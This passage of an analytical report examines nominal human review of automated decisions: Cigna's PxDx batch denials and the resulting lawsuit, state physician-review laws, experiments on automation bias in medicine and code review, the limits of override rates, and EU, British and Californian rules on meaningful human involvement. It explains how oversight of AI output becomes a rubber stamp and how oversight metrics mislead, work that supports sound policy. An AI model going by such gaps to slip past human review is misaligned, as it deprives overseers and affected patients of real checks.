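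However, outsiders find these standards much harder to check. An inspector can count slides or prescriptions from records, but to show that a pharmacist lacked adequate time, the inspector has to reconstruct what else was happening that day. Ratios are easier to verify, since work schedules show how many technicians were on duty and start and finish times show how many operations overlapped. Neither record shows how closely the supervisor checked the work. An anaesthetist can document every required step after a hurried visit to the room, and an auditor reading the notes may see nothing wrong.

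## Insurers' batch denials and the laws that require a physician to decide, 2022 to 2026

In many American states, a health insurer may not refuse a claim on medical grounds until a physician has reviewed it. Such a rule does not limit how many refusals one physician may sign, and it might not require her to open the patient's file. Doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, signed more than 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022. Since then, a federal court and several state legislatures have considered whether approving a computer's refusals in bulk counts as a physician's decision.

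### How the refusals worked

Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") software compares the codes on each claim with the company's list of diagnoses for which it considers a test or treatment necessary. Cigna pays matching claims without involving a doctor, and the software sends the rest for refusal to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims. ProPublica reported that the directors signed these refusals electronically in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

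The average of 1.2 seconds a claim comes from internal company records. They also show that one medical director refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, a second more than 80,000 and a third more than 63,000. If the 300,000 refusals fell in the same two months, these three people signed almost nine in ten of them. If the busiest director had done nothing else for 42 eight-hour days, she would have had ten seconds for each claim. Cigna's managers could see these volumes, because each director received a monthly scorecard with the number of PxDx cases they had cleared.

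Cigna's busiest director refused a claim from Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland. In late 2021 his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna called the test medically unnecessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have proved without a test. In June 2022, seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid. The second doctor's letter referred to his records, so that doctor apparently did more than click to deny the claim, but still reached the wrong answer. Extra reading time does little good if the reviewer treats the company's list as final.

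Cigna estimated in one document that 5 per cent of people would appeal against a PxDx refusal. If one in ten of the 300,000 refusals was wrong, and 5 per cent of those patients appealed and all won, Cigna would have corrected 1,500 mistakes and left 28,500 in place. Its managers could then have taken the small number of successful appeals as a sign of accuracy.

### Why nobody read the files

Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed PxDx, told ProPublica that insurers don't want to spend more on reviewing a claim than it would cost to pay it. Former executives said an ordinary refusal, which involved data entry, a nurse's check and a doctor's review, could cost up to a few hundred dollars. Cigna had therefore been paying many cheap claims without question, until PxDx lowered the cost of refusing them enough to make it worthwhile.

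In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 a claim, and it added the test. If each refusal had cost $200 to review in the old way, the total would have been about $3.6 million, and Cigna would have lost money by refusing the claims.

Requiring a full manual review would work much like ordering insurers to pay for cheap tests, because they would rarely find it worthwhile to refuse them. That would benefit patients, but also doctors who order unnecessary tests. Muney argued that the list screened out unnecessary and even harmful care, and that reviewing each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors. At five minutes a claim, reviewing 300,000 refusals would take 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for two months.

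Five minutes per claim might also have been useless. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims they received lacked even basic information about the patient. Like the telemedicine doctors who signed orders for braces, they would have had to ask for records before they could decide differently. Obtaining and opening those records is probably a large part of the work involved in an honest refusal to sign.

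### Cigna's defence

Cigna describes PxDx as a simple way to pay doctors faster. It says it uses the process for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims that go through it, and refuses less than 1 per cent of all its claims this way. The review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. A doctor who used the wrong code can resubmit the claim, and a doctor in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a refused one. In a 2023 statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Cigna hit with class action alleging it used an algorithm*, the company called this an "industry-standard review" that verifies codes.

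Much of Cigna's response fairly answers the charge that PxDx kept patients from treatment, but it does not answer the charge that doctors signed refusals without reviewing them. If 300,000 refusals were 6 per cent of the claims PxDx processed, the software handled about five million claims in those two months and paid 4.7 million of them without a doctor's review. The 94 per cent payment rate measures how often codes match. Neither Cigna nor ProPublica reports how often medical directors overrode the software.

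Cigna also says that its medical directors have no incentive to refuse claims and that the savings go to its clients, such as employers. If so, a ban on per-signature payment would have changed nothing, because the directors' speed came from the system's design.

The dispute is over whether a mismatch between codes is a clerical error, like a missing date. If it is, a computer can reject the claim without a doctor's signature. Cigna compares PxDx with Medicare, which it says rejects claims administratively when the diagnosis code does not fit the coverage rules. But the letter van Terheyden received, signed by a medical director, described his test as medically unnecessary. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and denied the allegation about 1.2 seconds, but admitted using the process to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

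### The lawsuit in California

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California on 24 July 2023, four months after ProPublica's article. Their main claims relied on their employers' health plans, which said that a medical director would determine medical necessity, and on a California statute that allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, to refuse care as medically unnecessary.

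In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), filed on 31 March, Judge Dale Drozd rejected Cigna's argument that it had kept the plans' promise of a decision by a medical director because its doctors were the ones who used PxDx. Courts often defer to a plan administrator's reading of the plan, but the judge found that Cigna's reading would fail even under the most deferential standard. In his view, the promise cannot mean that an algorithm decides and the director merely "pushes the button".

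He rejected the same argument about the California statute. On the patients' account, the software refused the claims and the doctors could not even have overseen it in 1.2 seconds per claim. The ruling is the clearest judicial statement so far in the case that nominal sign-off does not satisfy a law requiring a physician to decide. But at this stage a judge has to assume that the patients' allegations are true. Cigna disputes them, and nobody has yet proved how long the doctors spent.

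Three of the six plaintiffs who sued Cigna over PxDx could not challenge its use because they offered no evidence that it had been used on their claims. Cigna's medical officer swore that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and the doctor, listing the codes and the coverage policy. Those three plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, had no such letter.

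According to the patients' complaint, a fourth plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, was told by letter in 2016 that PxDx had reviewed his claim, but he learned what that meant only from ProPublica's 2023 article. The judge dismissed two of his three legal claims as too late, partly because of that letter. His claim that Cigna had breached its duty to the plan's members survived because its deadline depended on what he actually knew. Some legislatures now require insurers to disclose their use of AI. A disclosure that gives only a name the patient doesn't understand may start the time limit for suing without helping anyone to sue.

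Three plaintiffs could continue after the ruling, according to the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025). *Joint Stipulation* (2026) lists only two, Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh, so Dababneh seems to be the only one left with the claim under California law. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its last corporate witness is due to testify in mid-October 2026. The parties have proposed a deadline of 29 October for the patients to ask to represent a wider class. The trial is set for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx, in Connecticut, shares the documents and witnesses.

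Since March 2025, orders in the case from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California have concerned the timetable. On 1 May 2026, the court extended deadlines for gathering evidence. If the case reaches a verdict, five years will have passed since the refusals.

### Whether federal law overrides the state rule

Cigna also argued that the patients could not use California's statute. Most Americans with private insurance get it through an employer, and ERISA, a 1974 federal law, governs employers' benefit plans. ERISA overrides state laws that "relate to" those plans, which could defeat most state attempts to regulate how insurers review claims, but it exempts state laws that regulate insurance.

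To qualify for that exception, a state law must be aimed specifically at insurers and must substantially affect how insurers and the people they insure share risk. California's physician rule easily passed the first test. On the second, Drozd reasoned that Californians can no longer choose a cheaper policy under which someone or something other than a licensed professional decides what care is necessary, and that a physician's review probably leads an insurer to pay more claims. The rule therefore passes both tests, and ERISA does not expressly override it.

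His second reason fits the economics of PxDx. The rule affects what insurers pay because genuine review is expensive, so the argument for the rule's survival would be weaker if a state let insurers comply with a click.

The ruling gives other states some encouragement, but it concerns one subsection of one state's law. ERISA can also override state remedies that duplicate or add to its own, an argument Cigna did not raise. An insurer that challenges Arizona's or Texas's rule could still raise it.

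### What the state laws require

California amended its statute in 2024 with *SB-1120 Health care coverage*, which builds on the existing rule that a licensed physician or competent professional makes decisions about medical necessity. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the act requires an insurer that uses AI or other software to ensure that determinations rest on the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, and the software may not itself determine medical necessity. A health plan that wilfully violates these provisions commits a crime, according to CalMatters, a news organisation that publishes the state's bill digests.

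An Arizona law that took effect on 1 July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to "individually review the denial" of any claim that the insurer wants to refuse as medically unnecessary. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. The same duties apply to denials of prior authorisation, according to the Arizona House of Representatives.

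The table compares the two states on the points that have mattered for other kinds of sign-off.

| | California | Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| Who must decide | A licensed physician or another competent licensed professional | The insurer's medical director |
| What the decision must take into account | The patient's medical history and individual circumstances | Not listed, but the director must review each refusal individually |
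| Minimum time per case | None (urgent requests have a maximum of 72 hours) | None |
| Cap on cases per reviewer | None | None |
| Record | The reasons for the refusal | For treatment refused in advance, the reasons and the director responsible |
| Who audits | The state regulators of health plans and insurers | Nobody named in the new sections |
| How reviewers may be paid | No rule | No rule |

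*California SB 1120* (2024) requires an insurer to answer an urgent request within 72 hours of receiving the information it needs. The deadline protects patients who are waiting for care, but it also pushes reviewers to work faster. An insurer with too few reviewers can meet it by hiring more or by having them spend less time reading each request.

Since 26 September 2025, Arizona has no longer required the medical director who refuses to authorise treatment to sign the written refusal, according to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*. The insurer must still explain the refusal and must keep an internal record of who was responsible. Little is lost by dropping the signature if signing took only a click. The internal record is more useful, because a regulator who obtained it could count how many refusals each director had made.

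Nebraska and Texas regulate the software, according to a summary by the American Medical Association. In Nebraska, an AI algorithm cannot be the sole basis for denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity, and insurers must disclose their use of AI in these reviews. Texas bars companies that review claims from relying "wholly or partly" on an automated decision system to deny care, but they may use one for administrative support or to detect fraud. The state's insurance commissioner may audit and inspect these systems.

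Nebraska's test is easy to pass if a physician's approval counts as a second basis for the decision, since even a medical director who approves 50 refusals in ten seconds has arguably contributed something. The Texas wording avoids this problem, because a system that selects claims for refusal has at least partly made the decision. An insurer would probably reply that sorting claims is administrative support.

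### Whether the laws would have stopped a 1.2-second sign-off

California already required a physician to decide in 2022, but the rule did not stop Cigna from using PxDx, as it had for more than a decade. Maryland also required insurers' doctors to be objective and flexible when assessing cases. Its insurance regulator told ProPublica that a director who only rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying. A former executive who helped conceive PxDx said that Cigna officials worried about a "legal gray zone" but that the company's lawyers approved the system.

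The newer laws are clearer. Arizona's would forbid the practice ProPublica described, because nobody can individually review 50 claims in ten seconds, and a director who sees only the software's result relies solely on it. California's amended statute would also forbid it, because a decision based on codes alone ignores the patient's history. Texas's law would forbid it if PxDx counts as an automated decision system, while Nebraska's probably would not.

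The definitions matter because Cigna insists that PxDx involves no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning. California's act covers any "software tool", so that argument would not help the company there. Arizona's text does not mention technology and applies equally to a spreadsheet or a junior clerk. An earlier version, the Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2175* (2025), would have banned the use of AI to refuse claims on any ground involving medical judgement. An insurer could have spent years in court arguing about whether matching codes is AI, so the final wording is probably stronger for this kind of system.

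All four laws leave another gap, because their physician requirements apply only to refusals on grounds of medical necessity. Amanda Bredlow, one of the California plaintiffs, received a refusal that called the procedure code "missing or invalid". If an insurer can describe a mismatch as a coding fault, it may not need to pay a physician to sign the refusal, and the patient gets the same bill.

Even a clear ban works only if someone notices when it is broken. Neither California's nor Arizona's law sets a cap or a minimum review time, and the American Medical Association's summary lists neither for Nebraska or Texas. Patients cannot tell from a denial letter how long the director spent on the claim. ProPublica could expose PxDx only because it obtained internal records. Texas can inspect the software, which would show how claims reach the directors, but an inspector would also need the directors'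 logs to know what they did next.

A much simpler rule, requiring insurers to report how many claims each physician refused each month, would have exposed Cigna's practice in 2022. A regulator would have seen that one physician refused about 60,000 claims in a month, a figure Cigna already had on its scorecards. An insurer could respond by spreading its refusals over more doctors, but at 100 refusals per doctor per day, 300,000 refusals in two months would require more than 70 doctors, and paying them would remove much of the saving.

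## Experiments on people who check AI output, 2023 to 2026

Even if Cigna published how often its medical directors overrode its software, the figure would mean little without the software's error rate. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing reviewers AI output that contains planted or previously identified errors. Most of these experiments have tested doctors on invented or past cases.

### Doctors who edit drafts and consult a chatbot

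Some health systems use AI to draft doctors' replies to patients' online messages. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed an average of 66.6 per cent of the faulty drafts. For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error, and only one physician addressed all four. Nine in ten considered the drafts trustworthy.

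Drafts have less influence in practice, because clinicians use few of them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined computer logs from a New York health system, where 75 health professionals used 19.4 per cent of the drafts. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts the saving at about 20 seconds a reply, which implies that a reply took nearly five minutes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it. But an edit is weak evidence of review, because a doctor can improve the wording of a message and leave a factual error in it.

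Having plenty of time does not guarantee that doctors catch errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 44 physicians had 75 minutes for six written cases, an average of 12.5 minutes per case. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered diagnoses, and the other half could consult a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

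Physicians offered sound advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and those offered faulty advice scored 73.3 per cent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the faulty advice lowered scores only in the three cases that contained it, it lowered them by about 28 points in those cases. Consulting the chatbot was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of participants did so. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether faulty advice was worse than no advice.

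Warning physicians when AI advice may be wrong seems to help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was again wrong in three. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's usual accuracy on tests and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on ratings by three other AI models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light is unreliable if the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, and a green light on a wrong answer might make a physician less careful.

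Reviewers do much better when they already know what the document should contain. A doctor checking a machine-written note of her own consultation can compare it with her memory of the conversation, although omissions are harder to spot than mistakes. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in machine-transcribed notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. In simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British family doctors who use such software, 41 per cent corrected nearly all their notes, but 16 per cent corrected a tenth or fewer.

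### Radiologists and pathologists

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment that found the largest effects of wrong advice, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious they look. They believed a new AI product had suggested a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced.

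Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, the proportion of inexperienced readers' ratings that were "unremarkable" fell from 63.3 per cent without AI to 23.3 per cent with it. The proportion did not change among very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

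A larger randomised trial found very little harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's answer in 32 of 5,264 readings, or 0.6 per cent. Twelve of these met the trial's strict definition of adopting a wrong answer from the AI. The AI was wrong only 120 times, so the pathologists adopted about a tenth of its errors. This rate per error is a better measure of the reviewers, because the rate per reading depends mainly on how accurate the AI is. Even by that measure, these pathologists were much harder to mislead than the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, where the AI was wrong far more often.

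### Time pressure, rare errors and judging first

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of time pressure. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' estimates overall, but about 7 per cent of the time they gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one. This happened no more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger.

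One common way to measure how far advice moves a person is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates 30 per cent, sees an AI estimate of 50 and settles on 40, the expert has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and her colleagues found that the AI's estimate counted nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate, and more when time was short. A minimum review time might therefore make such errors smaller without making them rarer. Unlike the Indiana study of Pap smears, none of these medical experiments raised the number of cases a reviewer handled in a day, so they give little guidance on where to set a volume cap.

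These trials also contain far more errors than most reviewers would meet at work, with errors in four of 18 drafts or three of six cases. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites a laboratory experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did and 30 per cent when one in 100 did. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports the same pattern in breast screening. Reviewers of an AI system that seldom errs may therefore miss a larger share of its errors than these trials suggest.

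Neither a second reviewer nor seeded errors fully solves this. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that people who all see the same low rate of problems may make the same mistakes, so extra reviewers help less than expected. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases to the workload did not make screening more sensitive than having two people read each image. Seeded errors can still measure a reviewer's miss rate.

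Another possible safeguard is to make the reviewer decide before seeing the machine's answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw the answer and sources given by an AI system called CORA, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, as they changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

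The researchers had recorded each physician's first answer, so they could measure separately two skills that an average would combine. When the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, the physician switched 64.3 per cent of the time. When the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the original answer 64.6 per cent of the time. Physicians kept their correct answer only 34.8 per cent of the time if they thought a source supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 92 per cent if they thought none did.

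These last two figures come from 23 and 25 decisions, and a physician who was already wavering may have judged the sources more generously. But the physicians had looked at the evidence and recorded a judgement about it every time, which is more than most rules on written reasons require. Nobody in the study saw CORA's answer first, so it cannot show whether judging first made them more accurate. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis, compared with conventional resources, both as a first and as a second opinion. Judging first also requires a full review of every file, which takes up much of the time the machine was supposed to save.

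### A software company that doubled its output

Programmers at most companies submit each proposed code change as a "pull request", which a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged changes per engineer with the help of AI. Submitted changes per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

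Total volume grew 3.1 times because the company also had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that AI reviewers covered rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent.

Together, reviewers were reviewing more than twice as many changes as before, although these shares make it look as if they were doing less. For every 100 changes before the increase, there were about 310 afterwards. Human reviewers commented on roughly 39 of the first 100 and 65 of the 310. The number they approved without a comment rose from about 50 to 150, and the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 100. Nearly all the extra changes were therefore approved silently or not reviewed by a human. The typical reviewer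 commented on about three changes a month throughout. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, but reviewers seem unlikely to have read three times as much code just as closely.

Despite this, developers undid a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and the share of changes that the company merged fell only slightly, from 91 to 85 per cent. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it does not show that human review had been useless, since AI reviewers took over much of the work and the developers may have been submitting safer changes. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality once approval becomes easier to get. The share of changes undone is also a crude measure, because it misses security holes, slow damage to the code and faults that nobody has noticed yet. He and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and nobody planted errors to find out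 what reviewers were missing.

Studies of open-source software differ on how often changes are reviewed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found no outside review or comment on 79 per cent of merged changes that people had written with AI. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), however, the typical project merged almost nothing without review. These findings can both be true if a few busy projects skip most reviews, because the second study calculates a rate for each project before combining them. Projects that skipped reviews seemed to choose by risk, merging 69 per cent of AI agents' changes to tests without review but only 25 per cent of the agents' bug fixes. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), changes by four of the five agents drew more comments than changes by humans.

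*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, across 224 organisations, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines declined for every kind of change, including those written without AI. This pattern fits reviewer overload better than misplaced trust in AI.

Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether a review worked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure. They had run general checks instead of looking for evidence of the particular fault.

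### What an override rate can mean

Employers often cite the override rate as proof that people are in control. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of sound outputs that she wrongly changes. The override rate is then

*e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

One number cannot reveal three unknowns. The table shows three invented reviewers who each change 20 of 1,000 outputs.

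| Per 1,000 outputs | Wrong before review | Wrong ones corrected | Sound ones spoiled | Override rate | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good machine, careful reviewer | 20 | 18 | 2 | 2% | 4 |
| Poor machine, idle reviewer | 180 | 18 | 2 | 2% | 164 |
| Excellent machine, meddling reviewer | 2 | 1 | 19 | 2% | 20 |

A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell the careful reviewer, the idle one and the meddler apart. If she planted 20 outputs that she knew to be wrong, the careful reviewer would catch about 18 and the idle one about two. To identify the meddler, she would also have to include outputs that she knew to be correct and count how many the reviewer changed. Chanda's study measured both the errors caught and the correct outputs changed, since the researchers knew the right answer to every question.

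A high override rate is no more reassuring than a low one, because it can come from a poor AI system or a stubborn reviewer. Requiring a minimum override rate would be worse, since a reviewer could meet it by changing correct outputs at random.

### When review makes the result worse

The third reviewer in the table turns two errors into 20. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

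If a machine is wrong 1 per cent of the time and a reviewer catches half its errors, she adds more errors than she removes once she spoils more than about one in 200 sound outputs. That limit falls as the machine becomes more accurate.

Something like this happened in Chanda's study. Its counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent, while the physicians who had seen its answers were right in 82.6 per cent. The physicians would have scored higher by accepting every answer unread. They corrected 31 of CORA's errors but were wrong on 67 decisions that it got right.

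*AI Consilium* describes similar results in other trials. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial, physicians with GPT-4 managed patients' care better but took longer, and they did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. In Everett's trial, physicians working with AI were not automatically better than the AI either.

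There are good reasons not to conclude that reviewers should be removed. Written test questions contain all the relevant facts, whereas a doctor with a real patient can notice something that nobody wrote down. Counting errors also ignores how serious each one is. A reviewer who catches five missed cancers and orders ten unnecessary scans has made more mistakes than she corrected, but most patients would want her to keep reviewing. A machine that is right 99 per cent of the time on average can also fail badly after a software update, when *e* jumps and even a mediocre reviewer becomes valuable.

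Having people review fewer, selected cases may be more promising. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations that the AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified. The paper also estimates the results if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, which were 56.7 per cent of the total. Screening would still have found 16.7 per cent more cancers per woman screened than in the group screened without AI, and called 15 per cent fewer women back for further tests.

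This is a calculation from past records, and any cancer in the normal group that only a radiologist would have noticed would be missed. The calculation may also understate the benefit, because removing more than half the examinations would make cancers about twice as common among the rest, and readers miss a smaller share of cancers when they are more common.

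## Rules and proposals for real human review of AI output, 2023 to 2026

An organisation whose staff read only the doubtful cases, as in the mammography calculation, lets a machine decide the rest. General laws about AI and automated decisions partly determine whether this is allowed. Under most of these laws, the answer depends on whether a person was really involved in the decision, which volume caps, time records and audits could help to show.

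### European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including tools that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) compares 37 British and EU documents on the use of AI in public services. It summarises Article 14 as covering detecting anomalies, interpreting the system's output, overriding it and guarding against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily. Another article requires organisations using these systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

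The act sets no maximum number of outputs per overseer and no minimum review time for each. It does require thresholds fixed in advance for testing the AI system, but not for the people overseeing it. A company could appoint a well-trained overseer with full power to override the system and then give her 400 cases a day. A regulator could argue that such oversight is not effective, but would have no numerical limit to cite.

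Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's third annex, and to 2028 for others.

Article 22 of the older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, interpreted it on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to lenders. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lenders who grant or refuse loans "draw strongly" on it, according to Matheson's *CJEU Delivers Important Decision on Automated Decision-making Under the GDPR*. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the court relied on the German judges' account, in which a poor score led to refusal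 in almost all cases.

Under this reasoning, if loan officers sign 1,000 decisions on people with poor scores and refuse 990, the score has in practice determined the outcomes, even though officers signed them. But the high refusal rate, like a low override rate, doesn't show whether the officers read the files. A lender could also approve a few people with poor scores at random to seem less dependent on the score.

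The penalties can be large. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, a trade-press article, links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Britain's version of Article 22. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026). A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, the use of software to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour.

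The act sets no caseload limit, minimum review time, or audit or pay rules. Ministers may, with Parliament's approval, make regulations describing when human involvement is or is not meaningful. They could probably use this power to specify that signing hundreds of files an hour does not count as meaningful involvement.

An organisation that takes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement must inform the person affected, let them comment, provide human intervention and allow them to contest the result. These duties give it a reason to claim that its reviewers are meaningfully involved. If the reviewers are signing unread files and nobody finds out, the person gets neither a real review nor these rights. Other laws may still help. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), on human review in British public services, notes that many decisions outside Article 22 carry their own duties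 of review and transparency.

The same act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as "entirely automated" only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A reviewer who could have read the file but never did would be enough to keep a decision out of that category, but should not be enough under the general rule.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, interprets the general rule in *Meaningful human involvement*, which says that involvement must be active and not a token gesture or "rubber stamp". The ICO's draft guidance, published on 31 March 2026, adds that reviewers should be trained to understand the system's logic, limits and risks. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, designing the system does not count as involvement,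 because it happens before there is a real case to decide.

Organisations have not applied the idea consistently, according to the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026). Mondaq's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice* reports that since May 2026 the ICO has had to prepare a code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account. The code is not expected to take effect until 2027. In October 2026 the ICO asked for evidence on AI agents and cited human approval of high-risk actions as an emerging way to control them, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026).

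### California's three conditions

The board of California's privacy agency, the CPPA, approved rules with a more concrete test of human involvement on 24 July 2025. Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as the expected start. The rules apply when a business uses technology to replace a human decision, or to "substantially replace" one by using the output without human involvement. According to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

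The second condition comes closest to a duty to read the file. A reviewer who looks only at a score fails it if the file holds anything else relevant to the decision. The definition also avoids arguments like Cigna's about what counts as AI, because it covers any computation on personal information that replaces a human decision. The CPPA rejected a request to put the term AI back, according to its *FSOR Appendix B*.

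A business whose reviewer does not meet the conditions must describe the reviewer's role to consumers, for instance by disclosing that the reviewer cannot overrule the software, according to the National Law Review. Few businesses would want to disclose that. But a business that believes its reviewers qualify does not have to describe them, and the test does not require a log that would let anyone check whether they do.

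The table covers only what each law requires in its test of human involvement or oversight.

| | Number | Record | Audit of reviewers | Pay rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No cap or minimum time | No log of review time | None | None |
| GDPR, Article 22 after SCHUFA | None | None | None | None |
| Britain's 2025 act | None, though ministers may define the test further | Information for the person, if involvement was not meaningful | None | None |
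| California's rules | None | Description of a reviewer who fails the test | None | None |

Yorke found the same pattern in the documents she studied, which expect testing and oversight but leave most measures and thresholds to organisations. One of the few figures she reports is an illustrative threshold from a British testing framework, which says reviewers should judge more than 80 per cent of sampled outputs acceptable. The threshold measures the quality of the AI's output, so a reviewer who accepted everything would help the system pass.

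### Proposals that supply the numbers

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, recommends a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, set by risk level and time period. The organisation would track approvals per hour, dwell time (how long a reviewer spends on an item), the age of the queue, the override rate and the share of seeded errors caught. If the load exceeded the limit, it would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Because a company can pause its own software, a cap on AI review need not leave customers waiting, as a cap on pharmacists' work can.

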